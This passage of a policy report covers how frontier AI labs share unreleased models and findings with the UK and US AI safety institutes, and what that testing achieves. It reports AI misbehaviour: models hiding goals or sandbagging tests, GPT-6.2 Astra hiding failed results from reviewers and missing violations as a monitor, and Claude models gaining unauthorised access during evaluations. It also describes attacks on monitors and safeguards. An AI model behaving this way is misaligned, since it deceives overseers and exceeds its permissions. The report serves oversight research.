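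Labs can limit the damage by sharing different information with different recipients. Kolt and colleagues suggest telling only the government how a model was built, while telling other developers and independent experts about risks and safeguards. Within government, a lab might send details of dangerous biological capabilities to some agencies and not others. They also suggest removing a company's name from reports that circulate in the industry, though readers could often guess it because there are only a handful of frontier labs. Reports to trusted government bodies would keep the name.

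Labs also worry that a government will use what they share against them. Pistillo and Stix think labs will speak more freely to an institute that can't fine them, such as AISI or CAISI. The EU's AI Office does have enforcement powers, so Pistillo and Stix propose a firewall between its testers and its enforcers. Another option is to spare companies some penalties for problems they report themselves, as EU competition law does for the first member of a cartel to come forward with enough evidence. These measures rely on labs being open, so labs would still choose what to share.

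Institutes can also pass information to each other. According to UK AISI, the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research and access to models. UK AISI's agreement with Australia's institute, announced in May 2026, covers research findings and good practice in evaluation. Sharing findings is much easier for a lab to accept, because it doesn't give another government access to an unreleased model.

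### What should labs report, and when?

Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, leading developers promised to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details that they can't make public. The commitments don't specify which details to share or when, and several researchers have proposed answers.

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, focus on what labs should report. They propose that labs tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the data, computing power and methods. Labs would also report test results, incidents and signs of dangerous abilities, and describe their safeguards. A developer could receive reports on other developers' risks and safeguards only if it contributed its own. This gives labs a reason to join, although one well ahead of its competitors might decide it had little to learn from them. Kolt and colleagues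 leave open when labs should report. A lab might do so a fixed number of days before release, or when a model reaches a certain level of risk, though they note that risk levels may be harder to define.

Pistillo and Stix break each dangerous capability into simpler skills that a model must have first. They propose that a lab notify its national institute as soon as an internal test finds one of these skills. Their main example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Such a model would first need to reason about itself and about the people overseeing it. Later it might understand that it would do better to hide its goals, and later still it might deliberately do badly in tests. An institute told about each step could prepare for the next one, perhaps months before release.

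The scheme depends on dangerous abilities developing in a predictable order, and on labs agreeing on that order. If one new model gained several of these abilities at once, the institute would get all its warnings on the same day. The early steps also lose their value as warnings once every new model passes them. Even so, a report during development gives a government more time than a system card on release day.

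The newest of these proposals concerns models at work inside the labs. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include models that the public can also use, if the lab gives them sensitive jobs such as writing training code or evaluating other models. They list questions that a lab could answer without handing over a model:

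- How long do the models usually work without a person steering them: seconds, hours or days?
- What share of the changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- How much of the computing power for running models inside the company goes to these sensitive jobs?
- Has the lab tested whether a model can fool the systems that monitor it?

The answers would help an institute judge how much damage a faulty or disobedient model could do before anyone noticed. If a model works alone for days and nobody reviews most of its changes, it could introduce errors into the next model's training. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs publish only summaries and give the details to regulators or to outsiders who sign confidentiality agreements. They also suggest new benchmark scores after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that is sooner. They admit that even with confidentiality,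 labs may still worry that a regulator will dislike what it reads.

Labs already disclose some information about how they use AI internally. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its staff became four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic also let a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities. AISI or CAISI could ask every lab it has an agreement with to allow the same three-week test.

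## How does the United States control early access, and what does that mean for its allies?

A lab that is willing to show AISI an unreleased model may have to wait until the US government has finished with it. Most of the leading labs are American companies, and since June 2026 the White House has influenced who gets their strongest models first. It does this mainly through Executive Order 14409, which is short and largely voluntary, but labs have changed their launch plans when officials asked them to.

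### What the order provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Anthropic held Mythos back from the public and gave a preview to 150 organisations involved in cyber defence, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. The order gives the government a role in this kind of staged release.

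The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* requires security agencies to build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. A model that passes a threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, sets the threshold and so, in effect, decides which models are covered. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the homeland security department's cyber agency. NIST has only a consulting role in designing the system, and the order doesn't mention CAISI, although CAISI already had testing agreements with the labs.

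The next steps are voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and security. The developer and the government also together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe the period as the 30 days before public release, which can be much later. If a lab planned to give a model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, 61 days before the public. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners can have a model to themselves. A lab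 and the government could therefore agree never to release a model more widely.

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, with AI companies and infrastructure operators taking part voluntarily. If several banks use AI to scan the same software, they may all find the same flaw and send separate reports to the software's maintainers. The clearinghouse should coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches.

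One clause of the executive order says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concluded that developers would keep control over when they release their models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing anyway without a statute authorising it, and the order doesn't invoke one.

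An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said the shorter period would let labs take part without delaying releases. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*, Sacks also said the government would review only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". The NSA seems to want more. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director said in August that it wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part.

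Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects in Breaking Defense: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The benchmark is secret, so a company can't contest the result, and the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. But Koopman's objection is strongest once a model is on sale, because the NSA can't test an unreleased model unless somebody gives it access.

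### Two launches in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department instead used a compulsory power. It applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The government blocked Anthropic from releasing the models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

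Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. An online service usually doesn't know its users' nationalities, and US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Shutting the models down was probably the simplest way to be sure of complying.

The ban also cut off cyber defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred cyber and technology executives, including some from Google and Adobe, asked the administration to lift it, saying that security teams needed AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The government restored access after weeks of negotiations, during which it worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security. Both models were available again by mid-July.

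For allies, the scope of the ban matters more than its length. A ban on every foreign national applies equally to a British government tester and a hacker working for a hostile state. The Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

Two weeks later, the government intervened in an OpenAI release. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to all its customers on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman introduced the change with the words "Bad news". Officials approved the users one by one, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day, 13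 days later than planned.

### A clearinghouse and an unpublished framework

In July the White House launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that it would have a second role. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the government would have to approve the lists of organisations that could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models, which each company had kept for itself. The order's paragraph on the clearinghouse covers only software flaws. Its paragraph on trusted partners has developers "collaborate" with the government on choosing them, but does not give the government a veto.

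The White House disputed this. It gives no "approvals for AI releases", one of its officials told CNBC, and companies take part by choice.

The rules for early access were due by 1 August. On 3 August an official confirmed that they were final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House went through them with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and said it had no plans to publish them. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

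The best account of the contents comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke to Axios. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they said that the framework:

- covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition;
- excludes open-weight models;
- keeps a model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does;
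- has officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so no single office is in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes testing more realistic, because the government examines something close to what customers will use, but it leaves less time to fix any serious problems the tests find. A lab that learns of a problem three weeks before launch will probably add a filter rather than alter the training, as it could have done if it had found the problem earlier.

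Excluding open models leaves a large gap. A free model that can hack well is as useful to a criminal as a paid one, and its developer can't withdraw it after release. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and the White House would have had little success asking their developers to cooperate. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Axios (2026)).

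According to CBS News, the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September. Nor had it done so by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. No public version seems to have appeared since.

The White House has added a second voluntary arrangement, an accord on self-regulation that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would hire an external safety auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord covers how labs supervise themselves,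 and its published deadlines don't determine who sees a model early.

### Is this licensing in practice?

The fullest case that the government now licenses models in practice is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. It argues that the June export controls changed the meaning of every later request. OpenAI may have agreed freely to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market. The secrecy also makes abuse easier, because an administration could hold up one company's model and let a competitor's through, or give one political party early access before an election, without anyone outside knowing. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model,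 but he wants Congress to set the conditions and the courts to be able to review the decision.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based". In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

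The administration can cite the order's text, which rules out using it to create a licence, and the short delays. Sacks argues that a 30-day window fits within a normal launch schedule because labs already spend weeks preparing a finished model for release. No lab has publicly defied a request to delay or limit a launch, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did.

Just Security suggests that labs also comply because the arrangement suits them. The order directs the government to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. They asked to keep running A/B tests (trying different versions of a product on different users) without interference during development. The White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*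 (2026). Smaller companies and most open-source developers did not see the rules in advance. In September a coalition from the left and right called for the rules to be published, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

Labs that comply out of fear would want clear legal limits on what the White House can ask, while labs that comply because they benefit would be content with private arrangements that their competitors can't see. There is some evidence for both explanations. Altman was evidently unhappy about the delay to GPT-5.6, and an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. But all three labs took part in the private drafting.

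The release of GPT-5.6 worked much like a licence, in that the company asked, waited and launched once officials agreed. An ordinary licensing system would also include published criteria and a way to appeal. The order itself gives the White House no power to stop a launch, but the government can use export controls to do so. The framework is therefore voluntary, but calling it that is misleading, because labs know about this power when they decide whether to join.

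### The hold on British testing

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

Anthropic had apparently already complied. It had released its new Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and did not give it to AISI. Anthropic said it was working with the government to reach more domestic and international partners quickly. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

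A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners. The official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". This fits the order, which lets the US government see a model before any other trusted partner. But the order doesn't mention allied governments, and the people who described the framework to Axios in August couldn't tell whether an allied government could be a trusted partner.

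The US has a reasonable case for going first. Every extra organisation with an unreleased model is another place it could leak from, and a government has a duty to protect its own hospitals and power stations. But the US also loses something by making AISI wait, because AISI is much better funded than CAISI and its testers may find weaknesses that American ones miss. When AISI reports a weakness and the lab fixes it, American users benefit too.

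How much testing time AISI loses by waiting depends on the lab's timetable. Suppose a lab has a finished model 40 days before launch. If AISI and the American agencies work in parallel, AISI has 40 days to test it. If AISI has to wait for a full 30-day American review, it has 10 days, which is enough for standard tests but not for several rounds of attacking the safeguards and checking the fixes. If the lab launches as soon as the American review ends, AISI gets the model on the same day as everyone else.

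The administration then dropped the request. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, and Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). American developers could again share models with AISI before release without repercussions from the White House. Reuters described this as a softer stance on international safety work. Neither the administration nor the two labs commented, so the reason is unknown.

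The hold is usually given as 17 days, which is the gap between the two newspaper reports. It must have started earlier, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story appeared.

After the reversal, AISI again depended on the labs' willingness to share and on Washington not objecting. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner was still asking whether the unpublished framework prevents labs from sharing with foreign governments. Relying on London-based Google DeepMind wouldn't have avoided the problem, because Britain's memorandum is with Google LLC, an American company that the White House can subject to a request or export order as easily as it did Anthropic.

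### What governments share with one another

Allies can try to make up for missing access by exchanging what they learn. The broadest such arrangement is the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The members compare test methods and run joint exercises. For the first exercise they used Llama 3.1, which Meta had already made available for anyone to download. Using a public model was a sensible way to find out why different teams get different results from the same test, and no lab had to share confidential information with ten governments. However, the exercise gave the members no early warning about unreleased models.

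Agreements between two countries can go further. Those between the United States and Britain, for example, provide for joint testing and staff exchanges, but they did not prevent the request of September 2026.

Britain's other agreements, including AISI's May 2026 memorandum with Australia's institute, are with countries that have less access than it does. Britain and Canada agreed in 2024 to pool expertise on testing and lend each other staff, and they renewed their partnership in October 2026, the same month Washington reversed its request. Such agreements are most useful to a new institute, as Australia's was. AISI can tell it how to build a secure test system and which tests turned out to be uninformative, which it would otherwise need years to discover.

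### What findings are worth without access

Suppose AISI tests an unreleased model and tells an ally that the model can break into a common type of industrial control system. Even without access to the model, the ally can warn the operators of its water and power plants, tell them which equipment to disconnect from the internet, and put its own specialists on call for launch day.

Other tasks are harder without the model:

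| What the ally wants to do | With another institute's findings | With its own access |
|---|---|---|
| Warn operators about a new ability | Yes, if it may pass the warning on | Yes |
| Try the model on its own national systems | No | Yes, in a secure copy of those systems |
| Check safeguards in its own languages | Only if the other institute tested them | Yes |
| Judge whether the tests were any good | Partly, if it also gets the methods | Yes, by repeating them |
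| Get the lab to fix a weakness | Through the other institute | Directly |

The first obstacle is that a lab gives an institute information in confidence, so the institute may need the lab's consent before it tells another government anything specific. The American framework adds non-disclosure rules and classified results. Under the order, agencies share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but it has no provision for sharing them with allies. CAISI's published reports might once have filled some of the gap, but National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told it to stop publishing them, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. His office also made the request to withhold models from AISI.

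The NSA's role could give allies another way to learn about frontier models. The agency has exchanged intelligence with its British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts for decades, and they have staff cleared to read classified findings. If it shared its benchmark results, Britain's cyber defenders might learn more about a model's hacking abilities than AISI could find out in ten days. But intelligence partners normally need the originator's permission to pass such material on, so a warning might reach only the security services. A hospital's IT manager, for example, wouldn't see it unless there were a declassified version.

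Allies can get patches more easily than access to the model, because they need no agreement to install them. If the clearinghouse finds a flaw in a widely used operating system and the maker publishes a patch, a hospital in Leeds can install it on the same day as one in Ohio. But attackers can also learn from a patch where the flaw was, so organisations that are slow to install it are in more danger than before. American agencies will also look for flaws in American systems first. Software that only the British health service uses may get no attention until somebody in Britain can run the model.

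If Australia and Canada learn about new models mainly from AISI, a White House request that ends AISI's access to those models would also cut off their information. Direct agreements between each country and the labs, like the one Australia has with Anthropic, would protect them better, although the same request could cover every foreign institute.

A cheaper precaution is to prepare tests in advance. An institute that already has AISI's methods, a secure place to run them and a set of questions about its own national systems can start testing within hours of a public release. It would still miss the weeks of testing before launch, and it couldn't test a model that the lab gives only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

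## What has the sharing produced so far?

How much AISI loses by getting a model late, or never, depends on what its tests achieve. The labs have benefited most from the tests, repairing dozens of weaknesses that AISI and CAISI found. Ministers have received warnings they could pass on, and other researchers have gained measurements and free software. Examples of a lab delaying or limiting a launch because of a government tester's findings are much harder to find.

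### Repairs to the labs' products

CAISI's 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent is the best-documented case. CAISI found two flaws that, according to OpenAI, could in some circumstances have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. After more analysis, and with some help from ChatGPT Agent itself, CAISI built an attack that worked about half the time.

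AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards produced a less clear-cut result. OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. AISI's testers could still develop attacks that worked on almost any request, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they succeeded. AISI wasn't solely responsible for the improvement, because other testers spent more than 5,000 hours on the same safeguards.

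Anthropic had both institutes test its classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and they found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic described five of these findings. It patched one kind of weakness, redesigned its safeguards because of another, improved its detection or filtering in response to two more, and was still using the fifth to make improvements when it published its account. The institutes also pointed out where Anthropic might need more evidence for its assumptions about how people could misuse its models. That advice could be useful for longer than a patch because it also applies to the next model.

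The totals have grown since then. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report for 2025 to 2026, say AISI identified dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. These probably include many of the weaknesses the AI minister told Parliament about in March 2026.

Governments can't tell from a count of repairs how many weaknesses are left, but two institutes testing the same safeguards could estimate this from the number of flaws they both find. Suppose AISI finds 12 flaws, CAISI finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. CAISI has found half of the flaws that AISI found, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the institutes know of 16, so about 4 are still undiscovered. The true number would be higher if both teams used similar methods and missed the same flaws. Anthropic's account doesn't include the number of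 flaws that both institutes found, but a lab could easily give the institutes that number.

Most of the public evidence for these repairs comes from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details, and AISI's announcement does the same. The flaws probably existed, since a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product. The strength of the repaired safeguards is less certain, because the companies chose what to publish and benefit if the safeguards look strong.

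### Warnings to ministers and businesses

In April 2026 ministers used an AISI finding to warn businesses about a model most of them couldn't yet use. *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats*, by the technology secretary and the security minister (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), said that new models could do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. According to the law firm Wiggin, it also reported that AISI had found Anthropic's Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. The letter listed steps firms should take.

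Early access clearly helped here. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in describing its model as uniquely powerful, and without AISI's test, ministers would have had to rely on the company and the other testers it had chosen. The open letter shows that the finding reached businesses, but not that it made anyone safer, because businesses were free to ignore the advice.

In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament in September, Narayan (2026) said that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete in AISI's tests had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well ahead of that trend. Length means roughly how long a skilled person would need for the task. AISI had earlier measured a doubling time of eight months. If models can complete one-hour tasks today, they would be able to complete eight-hour tasks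 in two years with a doubling time of eight months, or tasks of about 28 hours with a doubling time of five months.

### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, went further in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026. They concluded that AI might improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it, and that this could do serious harm, but said they remained highly uncertain.

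Their argument starts from the limits of current safety methods. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that nobody knows how to make sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. Labs are also giving AI more of the work of building the next model. This could speed up development, leaving less time to assess each model, and make it harder for people to monitor the systems doing the work. If AI eventually improved itself without human involvement (recursive self-improvement), any fault that people had missed could carry over into later models. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

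The evidence that labs are automating their research comes from the labs themselves. Faisal reports that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' model use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

Neither figure measures how much faster the labs are working. If AI-led work took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, a lab with 26% of its work led by AI would finish a project about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would finish ten times as fast. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more worrying than the 26% itself, because the largest gains in speed come when people have little left to do.

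For cyber skills, the directors could use AISI's own tests. Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the doubling time for these skills had fallen from eight months to under five by February, and that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

The claim that oversight will weaken is the hardest part of the argument to establish. Faisal cites AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the model hid failed results from reviewers. AISI also had the model review transcripts that contained known safety violations. It missed the violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought. Labs already use models to monitor other models, and here extra information made the monitor worse. But this is one model in one evaluation, and a lab could add other monitors or more human checks.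 The directors' uncertainty seems justified.

Much of this was public before the letter. UK AISI had published the faster doubling rate in May, and a report on how human oversight of AI could deteriorate. The directors added newer evidence from the labs, an overall judgement and a reason for the prime minister to speak about it.

### What the government did next

On 30 November Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter and quoted its conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He offered companies independent evaluations by AISI and put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. AISI was to publish proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

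Some of this came before the letter, so not all of it can have been a response. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. The money his office mentioned came from the October Budget. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a set of protective measures on 12 October.

Other steps followed a cyber attack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. The government also promised an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would commit it to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services. It would probably have taken these steps without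 any letter from AISI.

Of what remains, AISI's warning plainly caused the publication of the letter and may have influenced the cabinet committee and the standards work. A committee chaired by the prime minister can settle disputes between departments, so this one could prove important. None of the measures announced that day gave AISI a legal right to see a model.

### Measurements and software for everyone

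Since November 2023 the AI Security Institute has tested models in areas that matter to national security and public safety. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of the trends across those tests. A lab can describe its own models in a system card, but it can't normally test a competitor's unreleased model. An institute that tests several labs' models in the same way can show whether an improvement is limited to one company or is happening across the industry.

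The AI Security Institute has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

This estimates how long a government has to prepare. If a closed model learned to break into a common type of server in January, an open model with the same skill might appear between May and August. Anyone who downloaded it could then remove its safeguards, and no lab could ban them. By this estimate, the 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 add to a warning period of 4 to 7 months. A government without early access still has most of the time it needs to fix its systems if it starts when the closed model comes out. The estimate is an average across AISI's tests, so an open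 model could catch up sooner on a particular skill.

AISI has also published evaluations of individual models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a study in the journal *Science* of how well conversational AI can persuade people. The American institute used to publish this kind of work too. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports findings from the two institutes' joint test of the model, which was released in December 2024, and a longer technical report gives specialists more detail. Now that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, outsiders depend more on AISI for such results.

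Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, may be its most widely used product. The institute made the code freely available in April 2024. Testers use it to write tasks, run a model on them and score the answers. The model can hold a long conversation or use tools, such as a program that runs code, and a second model can score the answers when there are too many for people to read.

Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They think it could become the industry standard and make it cheaper to start new testing firms. Shared software also makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test and find out why the results differ. But a mistake in how the software runs or scores a test could affect every user's results at once.

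### Has a finding changed a release?

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Mythos to selected organisations looks like the best candidate for a decision the sharing produced, but AISI's finding that the model was exceptionally good at hacking doesn't seem to have been the reason for it. Wiggin describes AISI as one of the users who received the model under those limits, which suggests that Anthropic had already decided on them. The finding may have strengthened the case for keeping them.

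The American government changed two releases in June 2026, when it imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. CAISI may have supplied evidence for either decision, but no CAISI finding appears to have been publicly given as the reason. These cases are therefore weak evidence that CAISI's testing changed the releases.

AISI's loss of access in September, however, suggests that Anthropic does not regard AISI's approval as a condition of release. It released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations although AISI had not tested it. The missed test still mattered. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can find problems, but AISI misses the period when the lab can change the safeguards before launch.

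There is much better evidence that the institutes' findings change what a lab releases than that they change the release date. OpenAI altered its safeguards in response to AISI's reports while preparing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Anthropic redesigned part of its defences. Users therefore got products with stronger protections than they would otherwise have had.

There may also have been delays that outsiders don't know about. A lab would rarely want to announce that a government had found its new model dangerous, and AISI keeps most of its findings confidential. Testing can also make a model safer without delaying its launch, which makes the effect hard to see from outside. For example, AISI might report a weakness six weeks before launch and the lab might fix it in four. A government that wanted to show its influence could publish, a year later, how many launches labs had changed after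 a test, without naming the labs or the flaws.

### Which results needed special access?

Some of these results depended on models or information that only the labs could provide, but AISI could have produced others with models already on sale.

| Result | Special access used | What would probably have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to OpenAI's biological safeguards | Prototypes, design details and models with some protections removed | Testers would have found fewer flaws, and found them later |
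| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | An early look at the product | A very skilled outsider might have found them after release |
| Warning about Mythos | The restricted model | Ministers would have relied on Anthropic and its other testers |
| Trend in cyber task length | Early access to some models | The same trend, weeks or months later |
| Gap between open and closed models | None for the open models | A similar estimate, if the closed models didn't refuse the tests |
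| Figures on automated research in the November letter | None, because the companies reported them | The same figures |
| Inspect | None | The same software |

Special access therefore matters most for fixing safeguards before launch and for assessing models that a lab keeps from the public. For long-term trends, access mainly provides results a few weeks earlier, which can matter a great deal to someone defending a hospital's computers but very little to a minister deciding on a five-year research budget.

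It is hard to tell how much early access helped CAISI find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, because its team had that access but found them in the released version. An ordinary security researcher might also have found them, or might have given up when they first appeared harmless. Anthropic also runs public bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic says these produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle attacks that need deep technical knowledge.

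A lab and an institute could measure how much full access helps. One AISI team would test a new product with full access while another, equally experienced team used an ordinary customer account. After a month, they would compare how many serious flaws each team had found and assess how many of the first team's flaws a real attacker could have discovered. If the two teams had found similar flaws, AISI could worry less about losing early access and have more of its staff test models on the day they come out.

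## What can testing and disclosure not tell a government?

An institute can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it once, but failed attempts don't prove that the ability is absent, because the next attempt might succeed. When testers report that they found nothing, a government therefore needs to know how hard they looked and how closely their tests resembled real use.

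### What a clean result allows

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards and every attempt fails. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300). At the usual 95% confidence level, the testers can therefore rule out success rates above 1%, but not lower ones.

Under a shortcut called the rule of three, if the safeguards never fail in a series of trials, the highest failure rate still plausible is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

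| Trials without a safeguard failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But the rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the model's later use, and both assumptions usually fail. Three hundred rewordings of one question may reveal little more than the first. Customers write in languages the testers didn't try, connect the model to their own software and leave it running for days.

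Determined users also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 different approaches has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone who succeeds can then post the method online for others to use. Banning suspicious accounts helps by limiting the number of attempts.

Some failures are too rare for any institute to find by testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real systems, found in a search of roughly 141,000 records of cyber evaluations. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a tester who ran 300 similar evaluations would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing a case.

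Institutes can reduce this uncertainty by pooling their trials and concentrating on the attacks most likely to work. They could also report the highest plausible failure rate whenever a test finds no failures. This would require no extra testing and would stop a minister from reading "no failures" as "safe". Only records of real use contain enough cases of the rarest failures.

### The July 2026 incident

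Testers also remove anything that might hold the model back, so that they don't miss an ability. In July 2026 this led to an attack on people who had nothing to do with the test.

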